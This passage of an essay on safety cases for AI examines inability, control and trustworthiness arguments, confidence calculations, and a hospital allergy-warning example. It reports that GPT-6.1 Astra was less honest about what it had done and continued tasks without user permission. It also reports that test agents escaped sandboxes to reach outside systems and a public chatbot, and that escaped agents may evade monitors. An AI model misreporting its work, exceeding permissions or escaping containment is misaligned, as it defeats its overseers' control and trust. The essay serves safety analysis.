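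Bloomfield and Rushby object that these frameworks skip hazard analysis and the validation of requirements. They consider these steps, and the assurance case itself, the most important parts of the process and the most prone to failure. Developers start from a few catastrophes, mostly involving malicious users, without explaining how they chose them. That selection omits harm from the model's own faults, such as invented facts, and small harms that become intolerable when millions of people use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby also object that the frameworks relied on weak tests and on further training of the model itself, which they say makes the source of the danger the safeguard against it.

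Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, reached some of the same conclusions in a different way. She found that developers lacked rigorous reasons for their numerical thresholds, and that the frameworks neglected catastrophes that several models might cause together.

The complaint about scope still applies to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks under a Californian law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. The framework would be of little help to a hospital worried about wrong doses. The complaint that developers ignore defence in depth is out of date, at least for OpenAI, which now describes several layers of protection around its models.

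As a remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby propose taking representative applications through all eight steps. They also borrow the nuclear industry's "design basis events", the worst events that engineers consider credible, such as the largest tsunami that could hit a plant. If a plant survives these, it should survive lesser ones. They admit that listing enough such events for AI may be difficult.

This approach has a gap, because some harms don't depend on an application. A criminal can misuse a model directly, and a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. No hospital or bus company can write the argument about those risks.

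### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore addresses the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and leaves out companies that build products on them. It says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In the same year, Clymer and colleagues classified the arguments a developer could use, and their terms have become standard. The three most relevant arguments here are inability, control and trustworthiness.

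In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A toy bus that weighs half a kilogram, for example, needs no pedestrian detection. The evidence comes from tests in which people try to get the model to perform the dangerous task. The argument fails if they don't try hard enough, or if the test task is harder than the real one, because a model that fails the test might still manage the real task. It also stops holding as models improve. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous in that field.

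The claim in a control argument is that the model could cause harm, but measures around it would prevent this. These measures include sandboxes (closed computing environments), limits on access, and monitors that can stop the model. They do the same job as the shuttle's guard, but the model may try to get around them, whereas the shuttle's learned component does not try to defeat the laser scanners.

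A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause harm but will not. Its evidence is the model's behaviour in tests, which can refute the claim more easily than establish it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems discussed the case in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

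OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. This is the bootstrapping approach, with employees as the first users. Finding no failures during that first use would have been less informative.

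Published cases still lack detail. In 2024 Anthropic released sketches of such arguments and said that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about these cases "nascent".

### An attempt to state confidence

Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for an inability case about cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch covers known kinds of attack, which developers can test for. Nobody can write a test in advance for new kinds, so the second branch relies on the developer detecting such an attack and taking the model offline within seven days.

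Barrett and colleagues worked through the argument for the seven-day limit, using invented levels of confidence.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 80% | 70% |

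A seventh figure, 80 per cent, is the confidence that the three tasks follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven figures gives a confidence of 17 per cent. Adding the doubts instead gives 150 per cent, which leaves a confidence of zero.

They then asked which doubt was most worth resolving. One was that attackers often go unnoticed for a long time. If the developer resolved it and confidence in the first figure rose from 60 to 85 per cent, the total would rise to 25 per cent. Another was that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. Resolving that would raise the total only to 20 per cent.

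For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day limit, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3 per cent. A full case is much longer, so its figures would have to be even higher.

The figures also need a source. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. In place of experts, they used 50 copies of a small language model, each assigned one of 40 professional roles, and allowed up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated (closer to the actual frequencies) than those of human forecasters.

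Good calibration is weaker support than it seems, because a forecaster can achieve it with cautious estimates that barely distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence. The procedure is easy to repeat, but it hasn't been shown to predict whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

The total is low partly because the method treats the claims as independent, although one team and one budget may serve all three tasks, and does not count a second line of argument for the same claim. Barrett and colleagues think that accounting for either might improve the result. A more basic problem is that Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of any remaining risk, and nobody can assess the risk from an unknown kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the wider world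 could withstand such an attack and recover.

### When the test environment was not closed

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities tries to bring those abilities out. During the test it can't argue that the model is harmless, so the safety of people outside depends on the test environment. The argument for running such a test might look like this:

- Claim: the test harms nobody outside the company.
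  - Subclaim A: the agents cannot reach any system outside the test environment.
  - Subclaim B: nothing inside the test environment matters to anybody else.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Subclaim A was false. Because the top claim had no other support, the closed environment was a single point of failure, like the single sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX.

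OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment" before its largest planned run. But closing one gap had given little reason to believe that no others remained, and in September another agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. This event looks much less serious than the first, but the same subclaim failed again.

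An open environment can also distort test results. An agent that gets help from an outside chatbot may score higher than it could alone, so the developer can't tell how much of the score reflects the agent's own ability.

A long record without escapes would also be weak evidence, because each new version is usually more capable than the last and so harder to contain. It may find gaps in a sandbox that held a hundred earlier agents.

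The incidents also narrow the disagreement with Bloomfield and Rushby. A training run or a test takes place in a known environment, the developer's own computers, networks and staff. The developer can list the connections to the outside world, analyse the hazards and write requirements for containment. It can therefore attempt the five early steps for its own laboratory, though not for every later use of the model.

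### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would take the form of full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

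The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in three groups:

- Alignment training: developers check the training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit flaws in the test environment. They also track whether models recognise that they are under test, and set limits beyond which work must stop.
- Containment: developers use partly trained versions of the new model to attack its own sandbox, and correct the gaps they find.
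- Monitoring: live monitors can alert a person and pause a run automatically, and the developer stores the agents' records where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Thezvi doubts they would be sufficient, but thinks adopting them fully would greatly improve on current practice.

Using partly trained versions as attackers is sensible because it tests the sandbox against something close to the model it must contain. But a list of good practices without a claim is not an assurance case. Suppose a developer claims that at most one run in 1,000 leads to an undetected escape. Testing this directly would take 3,000 runs without an undetected escape, and no company carries out that many frontier runs.

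The developer could instead argue from two layers, the sandbox and the monitor. If an agent escapes the sandbox in one run in 50 and the monitor misses one escape in 100, there is one undetected escape in 5,000 runs. This assumes that the monitor catches escaped agents as reliably as it catches others, but an agent clever enough to leave the sandbox may also be better at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses one in ten of those agents, the figure becomes one in 500, and the claim is false.

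According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal to external use. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxes alone. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the weak points. These are real changes to the design, but outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge how well they support their claims.

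InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) describes a plan from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set level of ability, but they leave open who would enforce this. They also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, an argument that a system is trustworthy would not be enough to assure it.

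Altman and Brockman would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures. Even a perfect measure could only show when a developer owes a safety case, and the developer would still need a hazard analysis to find out what might go wrong.

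### A language model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to warn doctors when they prescribe a drug that a patient is allergic to. A conventional program already checks the allergies that staff have entered in the allergy field. The model reads the letters and notes, which mention other allergies only in passing. The hospital claims that at most one prescription in 100,000 gives a patient a drug that those letters or notes warn against.

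In this invented example, one prescription in 500 conflicts with the notes, the model misses one such conflict in 50, and doctors overlook one in ten of those the model misses. The rate of prescriptions with conflicts that both miss is then 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 250,000, and the hospital's claim holds. But if doctors come to rely on the model and overlook half of what it misses, the rate rises to one in 50,000 and the claim is false, even though patients are still safer than they were without the model, when the rate was one in 5,000.

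The model's developer can't know how closely these doctors read the notes, or whether a junior doctor feels free to disagree with the computer. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs, which analysed the system as part of its social setting and found hazards nobody had recognised before. The work therefore divides roughly as follows.

| Matter | What the developer can supply | What only the hospital can supply |
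|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version, and notice before any change | A decision on which version staff may use |
| Errors | Rates of missed and invented facts in stated tests | The miss rate on its own notes, with its own abbreviations |
| Hazards | Known weaknesses, such as errors in long documents | An analysis of how each error could reach a patient |
| Protection | Logs, and connections for outside checks | The conventional allergy check, and a plan for when the model is unavailable |
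| People | Instructions and limits on use | Training, workload, and how often doctors act on warnings |
| Tolerable risk | Nothing | A limit, agreed with patients and regulators |

A frontier safety case would add little to the developer's column, because an argument that the model can't help anyone build a weapon is no evidence that it will detect the word "penicillin" in a scanned letter. The model's scores on medical exams are closer to the task, but exam questions are less messy than hospital notes.

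The hospital can measure the miss rate from its own archive. To be 95 per cent confident that the model misses at most one conflict in 50, it needs to test the model on 150 known conflicts and find no misses. If one prescription in 500 contains a conflict, people would have to check about 75,000 old prescriptions by hand to find that many. The hospital should also count false warnings. If the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of prescriptions, doctors will see about 25 false warnings for each real one and may start to dismiss all warnings.

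This evidence applies only to the version tested, so the contract should let the hospital keep that version until it has repeated the tests on a new one.

Some failures are visible only to the developer. Suppose an update raises the miss rate from one in 50 to one in 10. With one conflict a day, the hospital would go from a miss every 50 days to one every 10, and could take months to notice. If 500 similar hospitals use the model and their doctors catch and report nine in ten misses, the developer would receive about 45 reports a day instead of nine. It could warn every hospital within days, provided that the hospitals send it their reports and someone at the developer is responsible for counting them.
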